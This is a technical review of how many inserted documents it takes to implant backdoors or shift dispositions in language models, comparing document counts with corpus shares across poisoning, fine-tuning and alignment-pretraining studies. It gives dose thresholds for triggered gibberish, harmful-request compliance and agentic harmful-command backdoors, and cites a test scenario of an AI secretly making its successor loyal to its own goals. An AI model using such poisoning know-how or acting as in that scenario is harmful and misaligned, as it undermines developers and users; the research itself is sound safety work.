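# Document counts and corpus fractions as measures of training-data dose

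## Counts, tokens and shares as measures of dose

Developers can change a language model's behaviour by adding text to its training data. Some add documents about AI systems that act honestly, hoping the model will do the same. Security researchers add documents that implant an unwanted response, to measure how little tampering it takes. In both cases the dose is the amount of added text, usually stated as a number of documents or as a percentage of the training corpus, which is all the text used in training.

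For a single training run, either a document count or a percentage will do, since you can convert one into the other if you know the corpus size. The choice matters when applying a result to a larger corpus, because a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller percentage as the corpus grows. Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining assumed that the percentage was the relevant measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged that assumption by finding that about 250 documents could implant one kind of triggered behaviour in models of very different sizes.

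### How a model trains on text

Training software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is a number that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The software computes the loss over a batch of many text sequences at once, works out which way each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) would have to move to lower the loss, and moves them all slightly in that direction. That is one gradient step. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write it as

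θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇J(θₖ)

where θₖ is the set of parameters after k steps, J is the loss, ∇J is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move.

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, was trained on batches of 33.6 million tokens. The main stage of training ran for 450,000 steps, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. If a document of 1,000 tokens appeared only once in the data, it would make up about one part in 33,500 of a single batch and enter one of the 450,000 gradient steps.

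Training proceeds in stages, each starting from the parameters that the previous stage produced. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, trains the model to predict the next token in web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more selective mix. Liu and colleagues point out that the term has no standard definition, and they use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that blends specialised data with general data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a bridging stage with intermediate amounts of data and computing. These two stages produce a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant.

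Continued pretraining means further next-token training of a finished base model. Liu and colleagues reserve the name for a complete switch to new data, while other researchers mix in replay, which is ordinary training data that limits forgetting. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and some form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well. A share of the data is an awkward measure in reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the training text as it goes.

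### Count and share

The count is the number of inserted documents the model trains on. The share is the number of inserted tokens divided by all tokens in a named stage of training. Everything else in the corpus is clean data, which means only that the experimenter didn't insert it. Clean web text can still contain plenty that is false or nasty.

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, or one million tokens in all. These documents make up 0.01% of a corpus of 10 billion tokens, but 0.0001% of a corpus of 1 trillion. To keep the share at 0.01% in the larger corpus, the developer would need 100,000 such documents.

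If both runs used batches of the K2-Horizon size, the small corpus would last about 300 gradient steps, and an average step would contain three or four of the inserted documents. The large corpus would last about 30,000 steps, and only about one step in thirty would contain any. The model would train on the same 1,000 documents in both runs, but with far more clean text between them in the large corpus.

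A count alone doesn't capture document length or repetition. The documents that Souly and colleagues inserted averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the model went over its fine-tuning data ten times, so 5,000 inserted examples entered training 50,000 times. Repeating the whole dataset doesn't change the inserted examples' share of it.

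### The exponent α

How the required count grows with the corpus can be put into one number, α:

n(D) = n₀(D/D₀)^α

Here D is the size of the corpus in tokens, and n(D) is the count needed to produce a chosen level of response in a model trained on it. D₀ is the size of a reference corpus, and n₀ is the count needed there. Both counts depend on the chosen level, so a study that requires the behaviour on 90% of test prompts will report a different count for the same model than one that requires it on half.

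If 1,000 documents suffice at 10 billion tokens, the requirement at 1 trillion tokens depends on α as follows:

| α | Documents needed at 1 trillion tokens | Share at 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 0.25 | about 3,200 | about 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01% |

When α = 0, the required count is constant, and when α = 1, the required share is constant. Between these values, the required count rises with corpus size while the required share falls (it scales as D to the power α − 1). A developer moving to a larger corpus would therefore insert too few documents by keeping the count fixed, and more than necessary by keeping the share fixed. The formula also allows values outside this range. A negative α would mean that extra clean data makes the inserted documents more effective, which is counterintuitive but does happen.

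A power law is a convenient summary, but the true curve may have another shape. When Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their fine-tuning results, the required count grew roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. In their fit for GPT-3.5-turbo, going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the count needed for 80% success by about a sixth, which corresponds to an α of about 0.03. In their fit for pretraining, the required count did not depend on dataset size. They warn that other equations could fit the same range of data, so the exact form deserves little weight outside that range.

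### A share of what?

A percentage of training data is hard to interpret without knowing which training stage it refers to. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. In one version, they put about 500 million tokens of these documents into a continued-pretraining run of 1 billion tokens, with replay making up the rest. The documents were half of that run, but about 0.1% of everything the base model had trained on. In another version, they spread the same 500 million tokens through midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the data.

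The table compares that quantity with the stages of three training projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the other open model family in the table. For K2-Horizon and Olmo 3, the insertion is hypothetical.

| Training stage | Tokens in the stage | Share made up by 500 million inserted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, continued pretraining | 1 billion | 50% |
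| Tice and colleagues, midtraining | 50 billion | 1% |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 100 billion | 0.5% |
| K2-Horizon (largest model), supervised fine-tuning | 330 billion | 0.15% |
| K2-Horizon (largest model), midtraining | 1.9 trillion | 0.03% |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 0.008% |
| K2-Horizon (largest model), pretraining | 15.1 trillion | 0.003% |

Equal shares can represent different numbers of tokens. Tice and colleagues also trained models with synthetic documents from the start, at about 1% of both pretraining and midtraining, which was 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

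Moving documents to a different training stage changes both the denominator of the corpus fraction and the amount of clean text that follows them. It may also change the learning rate (most of K2-Horizon's midtraining stages used a tenth of the peak rate). Two runs with the same document count at different stages have therefore not received the same treatment.

### Telling count from share in an experiment

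The obvious experiment fixes the size of the dataset and tries several percentages. It can show that a larger dose has a larger effect, but not which unit is right. At a fixed 10 billion tokens, shares of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the invented documents above. Because count and share are proportional here, any curve drawn against one can be redrawn against the other by relabelling the axis.

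Souly and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind, with shares from 0.1% to 5% over 300 gradient steps. They tested the model repeatedly during each run and compared runs at the point where each had trained on the same number of inserted documents. By then the low-share runs had trained on much more clean data, so the comparison separates document count from share, but only over the short span of those runs.

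For some outcomes, the share is the natural unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted text without a trigger lowers a model's general quality. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is roughly the number of tokens the model spreads its probability over at each point. The increase in perplexity followed a power law in the corrupted share. It makes sense that the share matters, because training with a corrupted share ε minimises (1 − ε) times the average loss on clean text plus ε times the average loss on corrupted text, an expression that does not include corpus size. But the slope of the fitted curve changed as training went on and as models grew, so the share alone did not determine the increase.

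Growing the model along with the corpus creates a different problem, because their effects on the required count can offset each other. Developers have good reason to grow both, since a widely used rule published in 2022 puts compute-efficient training at about 20 tokens per parameter (called Chinchilla-optimal, after the model in that paper). But a larger corpus may dilute the inserted documents while a larger model learns more from each one. Suppose the required count is proportional to D^α × N^(−γ), where D is the number of tokens in the corpus, N is the number of parameters and γ expresses how quickly the requirement falls as models grow. If D is always 20N, the experiment measures only α − γ. If both exponents are 0.3, the count would look constant, even though a tenfold larger corpus would double the requirement for a model of fixed size.

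Souly and colleagues addressed this by also training their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual number of tokens. This isolates the effect of corpus size, but only over a fourfold range. Across that range, an α of 0.3 would raise the required count by only about half. An earlier pretraining study, by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, used the same number of tokens for every model size, so it could not measure the effect of corpus size.

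The clearest test varies the amounts of inserted and clean data independently, in a grid. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) did this for a triggered behaviour in a small fine-tuned model, with 161 runs that combined 25 to 3,181 inserted examples with 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The count of inserted examples determined whether the model learned the behaviour. No run with fewer than 750 acquired it, whatever the amount of clean data, and grouping the runs by share showed no steady trend. The ratio of inserted to clean examples affected where the behaviour appeared. Among the models that acquired it, 31 of 36 kept it almost entirely to triggered prompts when inserted examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did.

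A grid can also show that adding clean data sometimes strengthens an effect instead of diluting it. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Each prompt contained the name Michael, and none of the lists contained any German. Trained on these alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 ordinary number lists added, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Extra training steps on the original 5,000 did not reproduce the effect. The researchers attribute it to contrast with the clean lists, without which nothing in the data ties the German source to the name rather than to number lists in general. When they instead fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at a 30% share of inserted examples and vanished at both ends of the range. From that result alone,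 one could not tell whether the decline at high shares came from too many inserted examples or too few clean ones.

Some studies vary only the amount of inserted text. *Bioalignment* (2026), a study of whether models lean towards biological or synthetic systems, trained a model on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a special corpus of 22 million tokens. These percentages are fractions of the inserted text, not shares in the sense used above. Most of the shift had occurred by 25%, or 5.5 million tokens. This result is useful for anyone repeating the procedure, but the sweep provides no information about α.

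### Backdoors and dispositions

Most of the careful measurements comparing count with share concern backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the percentage of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears, and check that the model behaves normally on other prompts. The rate usually starts near zero and can approach 100%, so it is fairly easy to tell whether a dose was sufficient.

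A disposition is a tendency across ordinary prompts with no trigger, such as choosing honest actions or declining to seek power. Tice and colleagues measure something like this, which they call an alignment prior. It is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character, such as an AI assistant. Their test has 4,174 short scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. A model has some tendency on such questions before anyone inserts documents into its training data. Their baseline model, for example, chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set. A "required count" for a disposition therefore has to mean the number of documents that shifts the rate of the behaviour by a stated amount.

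The boundary is not perfectly sharp. In the grid of Pallakonda and colleagues, much of the backdoor behaviour also appeared on ordinary prompts when inserted examples outnumbered clean ones. Still, there is reason to doubt that the two respond to dose in the same way. A clean corpus contains a great deal about honesty, power and how AI systems behave, and more as it grows, but almost nothing about an invented trigger phrase at any size.

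Even if α is near 0 for backdoors, it is unclear whether it is also near 0 for dispositions. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Tice and colleagues cite that work and list as one of their open questions whether a fixed quantity of data is enough to influence an alignment prior as training runs grow.

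## How many documents implanted a backdoor, and what changed the number

Early experiments on poisoned pretraining data fixed the poisoned share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, inserted documents made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million.

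Zhang and colleagues tested four behaviours. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (including any private text in it) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger. Its documents showed an assistant always favouring one product over a rival, or stating a falsehood such as California being larger than Texas, with the aim of making the model take the same view with every user. They then turned each model into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. All the behaviours except compliance with harmful requests were still measurable afterwards. The gibberish backdoor needed far less than 0.1% of the corpus, surviving post-training at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

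In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens. If the required share were constant, poisoning would become less practical as corpora grew. But Zhang and colleagues' lowest successful dose was 0.001% of the corpus, or 1 million tokens, and either the percentage or the token count might have carried over to a larger corpus.

### Training from scratch with 100, 250 and 500 documents

Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, kept the gibberish behaviour but fixed the number of documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus, they did separate runs with 100, 250 and 500 documents inserted at random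 positions. They repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

Each inserted document was a stretch of ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because it meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor was not implanted at any size.

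Here are the same 250 documents (420,000 tokens) as a share of each compute-efficient corpus, next to the number of documents that Zhang and colleagues' usual 0.1% would have required:

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
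| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the same dose worked in both.

The gibberish response also emerged at about the same stage of training in all the runs with 500 documents, and the ranges across seeds overlapped throughout. Halfway through these runs, every model had trained on about 250 of the documents, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text by then. The timing was less similar in the runs with 250 documents.

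However, with only three doses tested, the threshold for this behaviour can only be placed between 100 and 250 documents. It could be near 100 for one model and near 250 for another without changing the outcome of any run. The pass-or-fail results therefore show that the required count was constant to within a factor of two and a half, which is consistent with a modest α. The similar timing suggests that the true variation was smaller.

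### Resumed pretraining and fine-tuning

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so for further tests the team resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published its intermediate checkpoints and optimiser state. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German, which is a more targeted change than a general collapse into gibberish. Researchers can also measure this switch in a base model. They can't measure compliance with harmful requests there, because a base model tends to continue harmful text with or without the trigger.

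One of these experiments varied the share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate followed the number of inserted sequences. Another varied how much clean text the model had already trained on. The team took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000-step run and trained each at the same low learning rate on batches made up entirely of inserted sequences. All three reached a high success rate after four batches. The last checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but this had no visible effect on the dose it needed.

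A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so four batches contain about 4,100 sequences and 8.4 million tokens. That is 16 times the 250 documents used in the from-scratch experiment, and 20 times the text. The required count barely changed within each experiment as clean data grew, but it differed greatly between the two. The figure of 250 therefore depends on the behaviour, the measure of success and how training presents the documents.

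For fine-tuning, the team used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public interface. Llama learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, but continued to refuse those without one. It usually also refused when the prompt contained a phrase that looked similar to the trigger. The number of inserted examples largely determined the backdoor's success rate across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

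GPT-3.5-turbo followed the same pattern, although it needed more examples than Llama to learn this behaviour. The team also taught it to switch to German, and it passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 inserted examples at all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000). Most of the points for the largest dataset come from one run each because of the cost.

In the Llama experiment, each dataset contained equal numbers of inserted examples and harmful requests without the trigger, which were answered with refusals. When the dataset grew a hundredfold, the extra data was therefore ordinary instruction data unrelated to harmful requests. Adding it did little to weaken the backdoor, but the experiment did not test what would happen if the number of refusals also grew a hundredfold.

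### Density within a batch

In the Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues compared batches in which inserted sequences made up 10%, 25% and 50% of the total. At higher densities, the model had to train on more inserted sequences to reach the same success rate.

Their hypothesis is that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on the inserted data. All the sequences in a batch contribute to a single step, and with common optimisers the learning rate largely limits the size of that step. A hundred inserted sequences in one batch therefore change the model less than one sequence in each of a hundred batches. This would also explain why the fully inserted batches took about 4,100 sequences, which provided only four steps. The team left the hypothesis for others to test. They expect the effect to matter little in real corpora, where inserted documents would rarely share a batch.

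Inserted examples can also be too sparse within each training batch to implant a backdoor reliably. Clarke and colleagues used number lists to teach a model to answer in German when the prompt mentioned Michael. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on 500 of these lists and 100,000 clean ones. They did three runs at each batch size and recorded the highest rate of German answers in each run. With batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, which contained at most a third of an inserted list on average, the model never answered in German. With batches of 128, which averaged 0.64 inserted lists, one run reached 30% and the other two stayed at zero. With batches of 256, which averaged 1.27, two runs reached 24% and the third reached 2%.

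The behaviour became fairly reliable at around one inserted list per batch, and extra clean data could push the number per batch back below that level. With the number of inserted lists fixed and a batch size of 128, two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. This dilution effect disappeared at a higher dose of 1,500 inserted lists, where peak rates stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data the team tried, up to 400,000 lists.

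A count can therefore look constant when the dose is well above the threshold and still fail near it. But one inserted example per batch can't be a general requirement, because the backdoor worked in the from-scratch runs, where 250 documents could appear in at most 250 batches, a tiny fraction of the total. The behaviour Clarke and colleagues were transmitting may also be unusually fragile, since none of the inserted lists displayed it.

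They also compared repeated examples with fresh ones. In one set of runs, the model trained once on 50,000 different inserted lists and a million clean ones. In another, it trained ten times on 5,000 inserted lists and 100,000 clean ones, for almost the same number of steps. It answered in German 84% of the time after training on the fresh lists and 72% to 77% of the time after training on the repeated ones. For this behaviour, the total number of times the model trained on inserted examples mattered more than the number of different examples.

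### Learning rate

Raising the learning rate lowers the required count, sometimes by a lot. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000 examples with different values of the learning-rate multiplier, a setting in OpenAI's interface. The model needed about 90 inserted examples to exceed 80% success at a multiplier of 1, but only about 20 at a multiplier of 16. This 4.5-fold difference is much larger than any they found when they increased the amount of data a hundredfold. Llama also needed more examples at lower learning rates.

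*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a paper on auditing instruction-tuned models, compared 36 pairs of fine-tuned models. The two models in each pair differed only in learning rate, although the random seeds may not match in half of the pairs. Sixteen of the 72 models reached a success rate of at least 60%, and all sixteen had trained at the higher learning rate. The result covers one model family and two doses.

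The Pythia experiments were less sensitive to learning rate. When Souly and colleagues let each checkpoint keep the rate from its original schedule, the backdoor still took roughly the same number of fully inserted batches, though the early checkpoint, which had the higher rate, gave noisier results. Still, anyone comparing required counts between two training runs should check the learning rates before attributing a difference to corpus size.

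### Position in training

For Llama, the inserted examples worked best when they were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came at the start, the clean examples that followed undid most of their effect. When they all came at the end, 100 worked well but 20 did not.

Oddly, 20 examples at the end of the run failed to implant a backdoor, although 20 at the start implanted one that partly survived the rest of the run. The only difference was that one model had trained on the clean data first, so something about that training had made the backdoor harder to learn. The model also needed more inserted examples at the end of a run of 10,000 examples than at the end of a run of 1,000, so in this case more clean data did raise the required count. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the outcome of poisoning depends on the path training has taken.

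This appears to conflict with the Pythia result, where the amount of earlier clean text made no difference. The two experiments differ in training stage, behaviour and dose, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict. The Pythia dose was large, and an effect visible with 20 examples could easily be undetectable with 4,100 sequences.

The effect of position also depends on the learning-rate schedule. The runs above used a constant learning rate. When the team used a rate that declined steadily through fine-tuning, poisoned examples at the end became ineffective because the last steps barely changed the model. Evenly spread examples worked about as well as before.

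### Clean training after the dose

A backdoor may not last once the inserted data ends. Souly and colleagues trained several backdoored Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoors' success rates slowly fell. All the rates started close to 100%, but they fell at different speeds depending on how the inserted sequences had been arranged. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three arrangements to compare, the team drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

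In a separate run, they inserted five full batches near the very end of Pythia's training and then completed the original schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Llama's backdoor was less durable. When the inserted examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero, however many inserted examples the model had trained on.

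Training aimed directly at the behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the German-switching models on questions in German with answers in English. In two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 examples, 100 of these corrective examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought it almost to zero, with or without ordinary instruction tuning beforehand.

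The figure of 250 documents applies to base models at the end of pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from such a small dose would survive realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but their smallest successful dose was more than twice as large in tokens, and their post-training did not target the behaviour. Anthropic's summary of the work by Souly and colleagues fairly limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

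### What the fitted curves imply

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations linking the attack success rate (ASR) to the dataset size n and the number of inserted examples β. For Llama they obtained:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

With no inserted examples, the exponent is −1 and the predicted success rate is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each inserted example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so the rate climbs towards a ceiling of 0.86. Solving for the count gives:

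β = ln[ln n / ln(0.86/ASR)] / ln(1/0.86)

For 80% success with a dataset of n = 1,000 examples, the formula gives about 30 inserted examples. Dividing ln n (6.91) by ln(0.86/0.8) (0.0723) gives 95.5, and dividing the logarithm of that (4.56) by ln(1/0.86) (0.151) gives 30. With 100,000 examples in the dataset, the same calculation gives about 34. The result depends on n only through ln(ln n), so the hundredfold increase adds about 3.4 examples at any chosen success rate.

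The equation for GPT-3.5-turbo's switch to German was:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

The printed equation predicts an 80% success rate at about 32 inserted examples when n is 1,000 and at about 37 when n is 100,000. Yet the researchers describe the same experiment as requiring 50 to 90 examples. At 50, the equation already predicts success rates of 95% to 97%.

Rounding may be to blame. The paper prints the base as 0.9, with a single significant digit, and the count is very sensitive to it. A base of 0.94 would also round to 0.9, and it moves the prediction into the reported range:

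| Dataset size | Llama, 50% success | Llama, 80% success | GPT-3.5-turbo, 80%, base 0.9 | GPT-3.5-turbo, 80%, base 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 30 | 32 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 32 | 35 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 34 | 37 | 63 |

The weak dependence on dataset size survives the discrepancy, but the printed equation is no guide to the actual number of examples.

The Llama equation cannot predict a compliance rate above 86%, but one Llama model trained on 100 inserted examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests.

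For Pythia, the fitted equation was ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β), which does not include n. It gives 80% success at β = 3.2. This value makes sense if β counts fully inserted batches, but not if it counts individual sequences. The requirement would then be about 3,300 sequences, in line with the checkpoint experiment.

The researchers found all three equations with symbolic regression, an automated search through combinations of mathematical operations, and kept only those with an average error below one percentage point. They warn that changing which operations the search may use, or including slightly different data, can produce a different equation. The search also favoured equations that contained the dataset size, n, so n appears in the fine-tuning fits partly because of the method.

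### Harder behaviours need larger counts

Two studies from 2026 suggest that more complex behaviours take more data, at least when the model is an agent carrying out tasks on a computer.

Pallakonda and colleagues varied inserted and clean examples separately in their grid of fine-tuning runs, and confirmed that the number of inserted examples decided whether an agent learned an unwanted action. But runs regularly reached the required 90% success rate only from about 1,000 inserted examples, compared with the few dozen that sufficed for Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo. The threshold was also not sharp. In one setting, four runs that differed only in random seed finished with nearly identical training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

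The other study concerns pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and then put them through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. The backdoor was a fixed, harmful command that the finished agent would issue when it encountered a trigger. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt contained the command. For one of their two triggers, the results after all post-training were:

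| Model and corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0% | not run | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | not run | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the other trigger, 250 documents left nothing behind at any of the three sizes, and 2,500 left nothing at the two sizes tested.

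Judging from the shares that Hu and colleagues give, the documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained roughly 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more text than in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish, but it had almost no effect. The two results are not directly comparable, because this behaviour was harder to learn and the models had gone through three stages of post-training before the test. Testing earlier would not have helped much, since a base model has not yet learned the format in which an agent issues commands.

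Every cell in the table is also a single run, and backdoor success varies widely between runs. At a larger dose, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the team trained three copies of each model. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the second trigger, success rates ranged from 24% to 84%. With the first trigger, that model averaged only 4%, despite training on about ten times as many inserted documents as the single run that reached 20.8%. These results show that 250 documents is not a universal dose, but they are too noisy to give a value for α.

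Hu and colleagues provide good evidence about the effect of model size. At the 0.1% dose, they trained all three model sizes on 100 billion tokens, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for each. With the second trigger, the average success rate rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. A similar effect could have masked some dilution in Souly and colleagues' from-scratch runs, where larger models had larger corpora.

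The content of the documents mattered just as much. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing them at the same 0.1% share. In the 4-billion-parameter model, one produced the 93% above and the other produced 3%. A required document count therefore applies only to the kind of document tested.

### Evidence that the share matters

Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a theory prompted by the near-constant count in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* They analysed a very simple classifier in which a share π of one class carries a trigger and a wrong label. If the classifier can only reweight fixed features of its input, the trigger's strength must grow as π^(−1/2) for the backdoor to keep working. If it can learn a new feature that responds to the trigger, the strength only has to grow as π^(−1/4). Cutting π to a hundredth of its value therefore requires a trigger about ten times as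 strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second.

This helps explain why small shares can be effective, but it doesn't predict a constant document count. The theory assumes unlimited data and doesn't include the number of documents. For a trigger of fixed strength, it predicts that success still depends on the share, so adding clean data should weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same while the share fell more than twentyfold, but the backdoor did not weaken. Something the theory leaves out, perhaps the step-by-step nature of training, must explain this result.

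Clarke and colleagues point to two experiments that found dilution directly. Rando and Tramèr reported in 2023 that a backdoor inserted into human preference data failed when it made up less than about 5% of the data. Schrodi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a hidden preference almost stopped passing from one model to another when a quarter of the training examples came from a model without that preference.

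The most explicit disagreement comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned the open model Gemma 3 on short answers written by a model instructed to feel positively about Catholicism, after filtering out answers that referred to the subject. They then asked the fine-tuned model to name its favourites and recorded how often it chose Catholicism. Doubling the dataset from 2,000 of these answers and 3,000 clean ones to 4,000 and 6,000 kept their share at 40% and had no added effect. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on the percentage.

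That range is twofold and comes from one fine-tuning setup, so it is much narrower evidence than the hundredfold range for Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo. The behaviour in these runs also differed in having no trigger, so the model showed the preference when answering ordinary questions. The clean answers came from a model that did not have that preference.

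## Competing evidence: triggered behaviours and general dispositions

Extra clean data did little to weaken most of the backdoors above, while the preference that Draganov and colleagues measured on ordinary prompts seemed to depend on the percentage. This may be because clean text contains evidence against a disposition but none against an invented trigger. A simple model shows how much this could matter.

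### A frequency-matching model

Next-token training pushes a model's predictions towards the frequencies in its data, context by context. Suppose that in some context k inserted documents continue one way and m clean documents continue the opposite way. If the model gives the first continuation a probability p, its total loss on these documents is

L(p) = −k ln p − m ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −k/p + m/(1 − p), which is zero at

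p = k/(k + m)

Corpus size does not appear in the result. It matters only if m depends on it. For an invented trigger, m is 0 and the best prediction is p = 1 in a corpus of any size. For a disposition, m grows with the corpus:

| Corpus | Inserted documents | Opposing documents | Predicted rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,500 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 20 times larger | 2,500 | 200,000 | 1.2% |
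| 20 times larger | 50,000 | 200,000 | 20% |

If opposing documents stay a fixed fraction of the clean text, restoring the original rate takes 20 times as many inserted documents, so α is 1. A developer who enlarges a corpus mainly with code and mathematics will probably add proportionally fewer opposing documents. If their number, m, grows only as the square root of corpus size, α is 0.5.

Clean text also contains documents that agree with the inserted ones. Let M be the number of clean documents that bear on the behaviour, and p₀ the fraction of them that already show it. The predicted rate becomes (k + p₀M)/(k + M), so dilution returns the rate to p₀ rather than zero. Reaching a rate p takes k = M(p − p₀)/(1 − p) inserted documents. The baseline model of Tice and colleagues chose the aligned action 55% of the time. From that baseline, a rate of 70% would take one inserted document for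 every two relevant clean ones, and a rate of 90% would take seven for every two.

The formula fits the result of Draganov and colleagues, where doubling both k and m left the effect unchanged.

The formula is still an idealisation because it assumes unlimited training steps and a model large enough to treat every context separately. If m is 0, it wrongly predicts that a single inserted document is enough, whereas 100 documents failed to implant a backdoor where 250 succeeded. The formula can explain why the required count barely depends on corpus size, but not why the count is in the hundreds.

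### Do models match frequencies?

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested frequency matching on small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that matches frequencies should split its probability evenly between the two.

When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models did almost exactly that. Among answers of equal length, the correct one received 47% to 49% of the probability in models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters, and 49% to 51% in a separate set of models of 418 million to 3 billion. (One false rule of a different construction was an exception, and there the models somewhat favoured the correct answer.)

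Random errors had less influence. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer received 59% of the probability when each problem had one random error, 45% with two, and 36% with four. Frequency matching predicts 33% for two errors and 20% for four. Solving k/(k + m) for m shows that the four random errors had about as much influence as 1.8 documents that agreed with each other, or 2.2 if the comparison includes only answers of equal length.

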